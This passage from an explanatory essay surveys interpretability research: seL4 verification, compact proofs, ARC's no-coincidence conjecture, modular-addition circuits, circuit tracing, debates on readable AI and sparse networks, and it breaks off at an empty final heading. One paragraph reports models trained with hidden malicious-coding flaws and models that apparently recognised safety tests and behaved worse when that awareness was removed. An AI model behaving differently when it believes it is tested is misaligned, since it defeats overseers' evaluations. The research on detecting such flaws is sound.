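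The best evidence for restricted construction is seL4, an operating-system kernel. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. While working on the proof, the team also found well over a hundred bugs that testing had missed.

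The team designed the kernel to be easier to prove correct. They avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, such as calling a function through a stored address. They let the kernel be interrupted only at a few chosen points, so that they did not have to consider every order in which events might occur. They also moved as much as they could out of the kernel, including most decisions about memory.

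The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. In 2013, members of the team removed the assumption about the compiler by checking the compiled program against the C code. The specification does not cover timing, so the proof did not rule out attacks like Spectre.

Size is one obstacle to doing the same for a general intelligence. The seL4 proof took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, excluding work on reusable tools. Even if effort grew only in proportion to code size, a proof for the 40 million lines of Linux would take about 50,000 person-years. Language models could greatly reduce this effort, since a computer can check a proof no matter who wrote it. The specification is a harder obstacle. The seL4 team could state exactly what a kernel should do in about 5,000 lines of logic, but nobody can write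 such a specification for recognising a dog or giving good advice. A method restricted enough for proof would also still have to produce general intelligence, which no hand-written system has come near.

Some restrictions on a network still hold after training. If every weight must be zero or more, and each neuron's output never falls when its input rises, raising any input can never lower the network's output. A bank could use such a network to guarantee that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, whatever the training data contain and even if nobody can interpret the weights. The participant's advice can therefore apply to learned systems, but nobody knows of a comparable restriction that would guarantee honesty.

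A verified kernel can also confine a program that nobody understands. If seL4's assumptions hold, a language model running on it can read only the memory it has permission to read. The proof covers only the kernel, so it gives no protection against harm the model does by means it is allowed to use, such as the text it sends to people.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to find the largest number in a short list. They then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each network, though none had been designed for such proofs.

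There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. As with the table for the counter game, a computer can prove the exact result by trying every case, without anyone understanding the network. This quickly becomes impractical for longer lists, since ten numbers would allow about 10¹⁸ cases.

A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. These networks attend more to larger numbers, then raise the output for whichever number they attended to most. To show that this gives the right answer, a proof needs to consider only the worst distractions from the largest number. One of the proofs therefore examines lists with at most three different numbers and derives a bound for all other lists, which leaves roughly 64³ cases, or about 262,000.

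Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies of this kind. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and proofs based on an understanding that matched the network more closely guaranteed a higher accuracy. This provides a way to test an explanation without relying on whether it sounds convincing, because an explanation that misses something important will yield a weak guarantee or a long proof.

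The method worked poorly on the parts of the network that no explanation covered. The attention scores, for instance, nearly follow a simple rule based on the size of each number, but training leaves small deviations with no apparent pattern. A proof must either check these one by one, which makes it long, or assume the worst case, in which they all add to the error. Suppose there are a thousand deviations of 0.01 each. If their signs are random, their total is typically about 0.3, but a proof that uses only their size has to allow for 10. Such allowances build up over the steps of the calculation, and the guaranteed accuracy falls well below the true accuracy. A large model has far more steps, so a short proof about it could easily guarantee nothing useful.

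### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that wants to predict AI behaviour from a system's internal workings, hopes to replace such proofs with arguments that can treat the deviations as random until someone points out a pattern. This works only if there is always a pattern to point out when the assumption of randomness fails. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

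The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits so that the output always determines the input. The circuit takes 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output has one chance in 1,024 of ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand matches. The chance of none is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

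Some circuits nevertheless have this property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit never produces a match, because it turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit and a short piece of advice about it. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The checker may be wrong about the remaining 1%, so the conjecture is much weaker than one that requires proof. If the checker had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. ARC compares the advice to a heuristic argument, the kind of reasoning that convinces mathematicians something is true before they can prove it.

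Even if the conjecture is true, people might not understand the explanations, and ARC does not require them to. It wants to feed the explanations to other programs, for example to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic. In terms of the five grades of understanding, people could then predict a system's behaviour without being able to explain it. The conjecture is also only that the advice exists, and finding it could be as hard as finding the circuits that Adolfi and colleagues studied.

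No proof or refutation of the computational no-coincidence conjecture seems to have appeared. *A computational no-coincidence principle* dates the conjecture to 2023 and adds that ARC had not worked on it directly for a while. Many theoretical computer scientists reportedly expect it to be false. One sceptic in the discussion of the post thought that some things are true for no simpler reason. ARC's researchers expect that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

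Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step towards closing the gap by working out when a network with random weights, like a random circuit, gives nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. If the function that each neuron applies to its input averages zero over normally distributed inputs, the network's outputs become nearly independent as it gets deeper and wider. The common function that replaces negative numbers with zero doesn't meet this condition unless one subtracts a constant. Dunbar and Aaronson propose stating the conjecture for these networks. If it were false, they write, inscrutable circuits could be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models.

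The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved on to methods of estimation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a program that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on samples. The program works out how the inputs are distributed, then how the values in the first layer are distributed, and so on through the network. For simple layered networks with random weights, this is more efficient than sampling, according to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Trained weights are not random, so the program would also need information about the structure that training created. ARC's researchers say in the post that they do not fully understand any non-trivial case of this.

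The post also reports that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no fast procedure can learn more from its text than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This brings its approach closer to restricted construction, since the evidence about the system would come partly from how it was made.

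## How far learned networks have been understood

Researchers have watched structure form during training, as ARC hopes to do, in at least one very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with about 227,000 weights that learned modular addition, which wraps round as on a clock, where three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They trained the network on the correct answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

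The network first memorised the training answers and did badly on all other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned.

### Addition by angles

They found that it turns each number into an angle. At one of its settings, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn. To add 50 and 80, the calculation goes as follows:

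1. The number 50 is 700/113 turns, which is six full turns and 22/113 of another, or 70.1°.
2. The number 80 is 1,120/113 turns, which is nine full turns and 103/113 of another, or 328.1°.
3. Together they make one full turn and 12/113 of another, or 38.2°.
4. The number 17 is 238/113 turns, which also leaves 12/113. The answer is therefore 17, and 50 + 80 is indeed 113 + 17.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, so it finds the cosine of their sum with the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here that gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the sum, which is 1 for a perfect match.

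One setting is not enough to separate 17 from 25, because 25 is only 1/113 of a turn away and scores 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation with steps of 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, 17 totals 5 and 25 totals about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network. Its loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five settings from its outputs, but fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas built from these cosines and sines, and the loss rose by only 3%.

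The explanation also solved the puzzle of grokking. The researchers tested earlier versions of the network using only the five settings. The angle method had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400, but the test results stayed flat, so nobody could have seen this from the network's answers. Test results jumped only when training, which also pushed weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers.

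### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that not every network that learns addition uses this method, so one explanation does not cover them all. They trained similar networks but fixed the attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each position draws on the others. Without adjustable attention, a network cannot easily do the multiplications in the school formula. They found that it instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle.

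On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 10 and 6 lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, so a midpoint anywhere on the line from 2 to 8 means the answer is 4. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza and the earlier method the Clock. They chose the name Pizza because the method divides the inside of the circle into slices.

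The Pizza method fails for opposite numbers. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different step sizes. The network that Zhong and colleagues examined got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in place, and 91.4% with three. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its outputs on a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Some of their networks ran several methods at once.

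This suggested that researchers hoping to understand large models might have to start again with every network. But in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the two methods are the same. They compare the shared method to an old theorem about remainders. By that theorem, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In their account, each step size similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and a few step sizes together leave one.

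In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They looked at whole groups of neurons with the same step size and found the Pizza's disc of midpoints in the supposed Clock network too. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the best-known explanation of a trained network was wrong about one middle step for almost three years. The circles, the step sizes and the scoring by cosines are still part of the new account.

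Networks that learn to multiply on such a clock had looked much harder to understand, because analyses found every possible step size in use. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this clutter came from analysing them with a mathematical tool suited to addition. With a tool suited to multiplication, a few step sizes stand out. The network treats numbers as powers of a single number, so it can multiply them by adding exponents. On a 7-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 2 × 4 = 8, which is also 1 on that clock.

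### Concepts in large models

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that large models contain many more mechanisms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a further complication in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A few neurons in language models respond to one recognisable thing, but most respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

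The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as directions 120° apart on a plot of one neuron's activity against the other's. The direction of the activity then shows which concept is present, as long as only one is present at a time.

Researchers try to recover such patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns a long list of patterns, called features, and rewrites the activity of the first network as a sum of a few of them. They then look at the texts that activate a feature and label it, or have a language model do this. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for genres of music that express discontent. When researchers increased the feature for the Golden Gate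 Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them.

A list of features describes the model's parts more fully, which is the first grade of understanding, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. To study that, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces part of the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that uses a small number of features to imitate what the model's neurons calculate in each layer. Researchers can then calculate how strongly each feature affects the others and the output for a given prompt. They show these influences in an attribution graph, a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt to the model's next word.

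Amodei gives the example of asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to activate Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had therefore used the state as an intermediate step, which its answer alone would not have revealed. (The graph also showed a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin.)

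Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples were successes, and even those explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

The substitute also leaves a lot out. When the transcoder replaces all the neuron layers, the resulting model predicts the same most likely next token as the original on only half of prompts, according to a summary in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers therefore make a separate version for each prompt. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that they add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. This version gives exactly the model's answer, but the added differences appear in the graph as "error nodes", which have measurable effects and no known meaning. The method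 also takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word and ignored another.

The graph may be wrong even in what it does show. Researchers can test it by changing a feature's value and watching the output, for example with *circuit-tracer*, a public version of the method on PyPI. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small artificial network for which a transcoder gave the right outputs but misrepresented a known multi-step calculation as several one-step calculations. Training rewards a transcoder for using few features, which favours skipping steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation match the intermediate steps is meant to exclude such cases. Some early evidence suggests that the problem also occurs in real language models, where two kinds of transcoder sometimes give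 very different accounts of the same behaviour.

### Unspoken words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs neither an autoencoder nor a transcoder. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) measured how small changes in a model's activity at each layer affect what it writes next or later, and averaged the effects over a thousand texts. This gave them, for every token in the vocabulary, a pattern of activity that generally makes the model more likely to write that token. They can then check which patterns are present while the model works to get a short list of words that it is in some sense ready to write.

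These lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. For "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7", the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in successive layers before the answer, 49.

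Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 questions that need such an unstated step. When they replaced the intermediate concept with a random alternative, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the corresponding new answer 70% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 54% of the time. They also replaced the answers directly, to check whether the pattern for "spider" simply includes some of the pattern for "8". Replacing the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than replacing the answer, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

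They also tested whether the model uses one pattern for many purposes. When they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words.

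Gurnee and colleagues compare this set of patterns to the "global workspace" described by a theory in neuroscience, a small part of the brain's activity that becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. In the model, about 25 of the patterns are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in its activity. Yet some abilities depend on them. When the researchers removed the ten strongest patterns at each position over a wide range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 got almost none of the two-step questions right, but its scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests and on judging whether a text was positive or negative hardly changed.

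So the model does a great deal that this method can't reveal. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. Its continued use of Spanish therefore did not depend on the pattern the researchers had changed.

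The method also covers only concepts that have a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues call it imperfect and incomplete. Still, people can now partly explain many individual answers from a large commercial model and predict the effects of some changes to its activity. That is real progress on the second and third grades of understanding, but it is far from an explanation of the whole model.

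### What researchers expect

In his essay, Amodei compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scanner. He bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was less sure that this would be soon enough, because he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that Anthropic had begun using these methods to audit new models before release.

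He based his optimism partly on an exercise in which one team secretly gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The 2026 workspace paper adds similar evidence. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, they included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers removed those patterns, the model sometimes behaved worse. But finding a planted flaw is easier than establishing that a model has no others, and Anthropic has published nothing that shows detection as reliable as its goal requires.

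Google DeepMind's interpretability team has become more cautious. Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on the modular-addition network, leads it. In March 2025, the team reported that sparse autoencoders had disappointed in a practical test of detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe, a much simpler detector that takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activity, did better, especially on kinds of message missing from its training examples. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, it said that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would instead choose problems where it could measure whether its work helped. In January 2026, members of the team described probes that help detect misuse of Google's Gemini models.

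A probe can work even if nobody knows how the model uses the information the probe detects. It gives people some of the second grade of understanding, prediction, but not the third.

Amodei and the DeepMind team disagree less than their tone suggests. Amodei's forecast is about diagnosis, and a doctor can find a tumour with an MRI scanner without knowing how the brain thinks. The two sides disagree mainly about how much reverse-engineering good diagnosis will require. The workspace method doesn't settle this, because it is a fairly simple tool but also explains some of the model's reasoning.

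### Is there a short description to find?

In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording doubted that learned networks could be completely reverse-engineered. They argued that people understand only what they can compress. A network that recognises thousands of kinds of objects has to contain a lot of information about how they look, and there may be no short way to state it. The only short description might then be of how the network was produced: its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections), training objective, learning rule and data. They thought the same might be true of brains, and advised neuroscientists to pay more attention to learning and development.

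The modular-addition network shows that Lillicrap and Kording's argument doesn't hold for every network, because its 227,000 weights carry out a method that can be described in a page. But so can the task, and Lillicrap and Kording were thinking of tasks like recognising a chair, for which nobody has a short rule.

The same network shows a weakness in the kind of description they recommend. Its architecture, objective, learning rule and data were the same at pass 1,400, when it had memorised its answers, and at pass 14,000, when it could add. Nanda and colleagues could tell from the weights whether it had memorised or could add, but anyone who knew only those four things and the number of passes would have had to run the training to find out.

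Large models give Lillicrap and Kording more support. If a model contains a billion concepts and each needs a ten-word label, the labels alone would fill 100,000 long books. Much of this must be ordinary facts about the world, which may have no shorter description. But the procedures that use the facts could be much shorter to describe. Exchanging "France" for "China" worked on questions about capitals, languages and continents because the model handles many countries in the same way, and a description of that mechanism need not mention each country. The many failed exchanges suggest that such simple mechanisms explain only part of what the model does. Nobody knows how long a full account of the procedures would be.

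Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the opposite conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that people can understand the algorithms by which networks handle cases outside their training data. They exclude memorised answers, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if the principle is false. Failed attempts to explain a network can't refute the principle, because someone may later find a better description, as happened with multiplication. Lillicrap and Kording similarly allowed that there may be a suitable language that nobody has found yet. On present evidence, Lillicrap and Kording are probably right that the facts in a large model cannot be compressed into something a person could hold in mind, but they have not shown that this is also true of how the model reasons with those facts.

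### Writing an ability by hand

The fifth grade of understanding is a stricter test than any of these experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be "runnable", meaning detailed enough that someone could turn them into a working program.

Researchers have understood small networks and small parts of larger ones. McCracken and colleagues mention that Andrey Gromov worked out weights that let a simple network do modular addition without training. In 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues explained how a network that recognises photographs detects curves, and then set the weights of a curve detector by hand. Researchers have also shown that language models often continue a text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what followed it, a rule that a programmer can write in a few lines.

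No one seems to have done the same for a substantial ability of a large model. The traced examples can make it look easier than it is. Long before language models existed, programmers could write code that looks up a city's state and then the state's capital, as in the Dallas and Austin example, and Cyc could already chain facts in this way. A fair test would be whether the explanation lets people write a program they couldn't write before, such as one that recognises sarcasm or continues a story well, without training a network.

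The closest anyone has come to rebuilding a large language model may be a version in which a transcoder replaces all the neuron layers. This version predicts the same next token as the original half the time, and the transcoder's weights also came from training.

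## Would a different kind of system be easier to read?

Large language models are hard to read partly because of superposition and partly because they contain so much information. If the main obstacle is the structure of neural networks, people could look for a different kind of system. If it is the amount of information, any system that contained as much would be about as hard to read.

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, mostly blamed the information. Yudkowsky and others had suggested that because nobody can read the matrices (the grids of numbers that hold a network's weights), researchers should build AI out of something else. 1a3orn thought there was probably nothing better to build it from, and made three claims:

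1. A general intelligence probably has to consist of a huge number of simple, similar units connected to each other.
2. Of the systems of this kind that people know to be possible, those that run as matrix operations are the easiest to inspect.
3. Any other model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would also be very hard to interpret at first.

The evidence for the first claim comes from animals and from the history of AI. Human heads grew so large that childbirth became dangerous. Birds cannot carry such heavy heads, so the clever ones pack smaller neurons more tightly. Octopuses evolved intelligence separately, also with more neurons. The evidence from AI is much the same as Sutton's. Neural networks quickly overtook the specialised systems programmers had designed. 1a3orn asks what anyone who disagrees would predict instead, but doesn't call this evidence proof.

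The second claim compares neural networks on computers with the alternatives closest to a brain. Biological neurons fire at different moments and the timing matters, whereas a computer finishes one layer before it starts the next. If the weights were physical properties of an analogue device, reading even one of them might be a large project. The claim seems right, but it compares neural networks only with other neural networks.

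### What evolution could have found

Several people in the discussion of *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* objected that evolution may have missed the alternatives because of how it searches. One pointed out that wheels can be more efficient than legs, but animals have legs because the parts of a living body have to stay connected. Another said that other forms of intelligence would be hard to evolve because evolution works in small changes. Each intermediate form has to survive, whereas an engineer can plan a machine that does nothing useful until it is finished. A third said that evolution works without understanding, so it favours designs that work without a plan.

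These objections considerably weaken the evidence from animals, but they don't apply to the programmers, who could plan ahead and still fell behind. One commenter replied that hand-written methods might have succeeded more slowly if neural networks had not replaced them, as they replaced the scoring formulas in chess programs.

The first claim is also ambiguous about what the units are. Another commenter noted that a computer chip already consists of billions of simple, similar, connected transistors. So any program that runs on a chip meets the requirement, even if people wrote it by hand. To rule out designed systems, 1a3orn would have to show that the software needs such units as well.

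The commenter who made this point also saw a tension in 1a3orn's position, because if researchers can translate a trained network into something people understand, people could in principle have written that thing directly. 1a3orn answered that a translation may exist even if nobody could have found it in that form first. For example, a decision tree can exactly reproduce any network whose neurons replace negative numbers with zero. The tree has to allow for each neuron being on or off, so 300 neurons may require up to 2³⁰⁰ branches, and no procedure that builds trees directly would ever find it. The commenter replied that interpretability researchers look for the algorithm the network really uses, which could be much shorter than such a tree. Since gradient descent found that algorithm without foresight, the commenter argued, designers with a good theory should find it faster, which may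 be true, but nobody has such a theory.

### How much of the difficulty is structure

1a3orn's third claim rests on the range of things people write about. A network that recognises photographs needs detectors for lines, curves, eyes and faces. Text also covers things that used to exist, might exist or could never exist, so a model that predicts text well must somehow represent them all.

A commenter agreed that an easily readable alternative was unlikely, but objected that networks add their own difficulties, such as superposition and confused representations that mislead researchers. 1a3orn accepted that the post had made interpretability sound too easy.

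Another commenter imagined "pyGPT", a version of ChatGPT that a huge team of programmers has written in clear Python. It has a chess engine for chess, an algebra package for algebra, and a list of facts that includes "penguins live in Antarctica". If someone changes "Antarctica" to "Canada" in that entry, penguins start appearing in its poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. PyGPT would know as much as ChatGPT, but people could read any part of it, as with Cyc. Nobody has come close to writing it, so the example doesn't show that such a program is possible.

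Some commenters wanted a compromise that still relies on large networks, but in which people fix how the networks connect and keep the model of the world separate from the goals. 1a3orn supported this but expected it to have limits, because more intelligent animals tend to have more brain tissue that is uniform and adaptable, such as the cortex. A commenter who had studied the brain disagreed. After a stroke, the tissue that takes over lost functions is mostly at the edge of the damage, and everyone's visual cortex is at the back of the head because genes lay down the long-range wiring before birth. Someone else pointed out that artificial networks also have fixed wiring, yet can learn very different functions just by changing the strength of the connections. Evidence from the brain therefore doesn't settle how far people can divide a general intelligence into separate parts.

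### A causal diagram without its labels

People who want a more readable kind of AI often suggest logic or causal diagrams. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argued that these look readable only because of their labels. His example is a diagram of the kind used by Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal reasoning. This is such a diagram with letters for labels and some made-up probabilities:

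| Node | Depends on | When it is on |
|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | half the time |
| B | A | 40% of the time if A is on, 5% if A is off |
| C | A | 10% of the time if A is on, 50% if A is off |
| D | B and C | whenever B or C is on |
| E | D | 80% of the time if D is on, never if D is off |

A computer can reason with this table. If A is on, D is on with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. Someone who sees that A and D are both on should give C a probability of 0.10/0.46, or about 22%. If they then learn that B is on, which is enough to explain D, the probability of C falls back to 10%.

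In Pearl's version, A is summer, B is a running sprinkler, C is rain, D is a wet pavement and E is a slippery one. A wet pavement in summer suggests rain, until someone notices the sprinkler. But the table and the calculation would be the same if A were summer, B a hot bedroom, C a lack of exercise, D a bad night's sleep and E an unproductive day.

Wentworth thinks that interpretability is about connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. By that standard, finding out what a node stands for is the same problem as finding out what a neuron does. Labels can make the problem worse, because a node called "tree" may not track trees reliably, and the name discourages people from checking. He suggested that we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, since at least everyone can see that they don't understand the networks.

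A commenter on Wentworth's post replied that the comparison was unfair. People chose the probabilities in a sprinkler diagram to suit its labels, and a neural network would be readable too if people had chosen what each neuron meant and set the weights accordingly. The commenter concluded that learning makes a system hard to read, whether the system is a neural network or a causal diagram. I think this is the right conclusion to draw from the table.

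Anyone who knows the rules of probability can still follow how the unlabelled table gets from evidence to conclusions, even without knowing what the nodes stand for. Another commenter observed that finding a neural network doing this kind of reasoning over a large diagram would be a huge advance, and a system built as a diagram gives researchers that much understanding from the start.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, agreed with Wentworth's main point but found the title too strong. A causal model with 5 unlabelled parts is clearly easier to read than a neural network that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem. But if the causal model had a trillion parts and the network had a quadrillion, nobody could read either, even though the causal model would be a thousand times smaller. Byrnes expected a general intelligence built from causal models to have billions of unlabelled parts.

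### Programs in a chosen language

A commenter who works on probabilistic programming was more hopeful about program synthesis, in which the learning procedure searches for a short program instead of adjusting weights. People design the language the programs are written in, so they can choose building blocks they already understand.

The standard example is a system for handwritten characters that Brenden Lake and colleagues published in 2015. It represents each character as a program for drawing it with a pen, which specifies the number of strokes, the shape of each, and where they join. Given one example of an unfamiliar letter, the system infers a program that could have drawn that letter. When it had to find the same letter among 20 in another person's handwriting, it was wrong about 3% of the time, slightly less often than people were. The system finds these programs by search, but anyone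 can read them because an instruction such as "a second stroke starts halfway along the first" means the same in every program. PoE-World, which learned Atari games as small pieces of code, is readable for a similar reason.

A sceptic in the discussion doubted that this would hold at a much larger scale. A model of the whole world would have to include etiquette and the knack of knowing which inequality to try on a mathematical problem, and it might be a billion times more complicated than the one for handwriting. Nobody knows how to name a great physicist's hunches in English. The program-synthesis researcher pointed to large models that people do understand collectively, such as the Unity game engine and a simulator of how epidemics spread. But people wrote those models, and did so for subjects where science already had the right vocabulary. Lake's system also depended on a known vocabulary,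 the strokes people write with. Nobody knows what the building blocks should be for recognising a face or judging an argument.

### When readability costs nothing

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that readable models need not be less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, and it can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A list of three rules was about as accurate on records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences.

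A search procedure found those rules, so this is another learned system that anyone can read. Rudin also argued that we should expect more of them, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

Her claim is strongest for tables in which each column already means something, such as age or number of offences. A pixel or letter means almost nothing alone, so a model of photographs or text must learn useful concepts before a short rule can use them. Rudin also discussed a readable system for identifying birds, which explains its answers by comparing parts of the picture with parts of birds it has seen. It was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks, but it used an ordinary network to make the comparisons. Her results therefore show that models can often be readable without losing accuracy on the kind of data that courts, banks and hospitals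 keep in tables, but provide much less evidence about general intelligence.

### Networks with few connections

For text, the best evidence comes from neural networks that researchers trained to be readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, but the aim here was a few dozen, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Having fewer connections makes it harder for training to spread one concept over many neurons.

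The team made up 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They removed parts of the model by fixing them at their average values, for as long as the rest still gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quoted text ends, an attention step uses the first neuron to find where the quotation began and copies the second neuron's value to choose the closing mark.

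Another circuit predicts whether a list should end with one square bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and predicts two if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, but over 40 tokens they average only 0.05, less than the 0.1 for one bracket in ten tokens. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error that nobody had seen is much better evidence for the explanation than a plausible account of the model's correct answers.

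Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. The team doubted that such models would ever match the best ones, and had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. One way to work around the computing requirement is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one and translate between them. In early tests, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed which mark the dense model chose.

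### Whether the circuits are real

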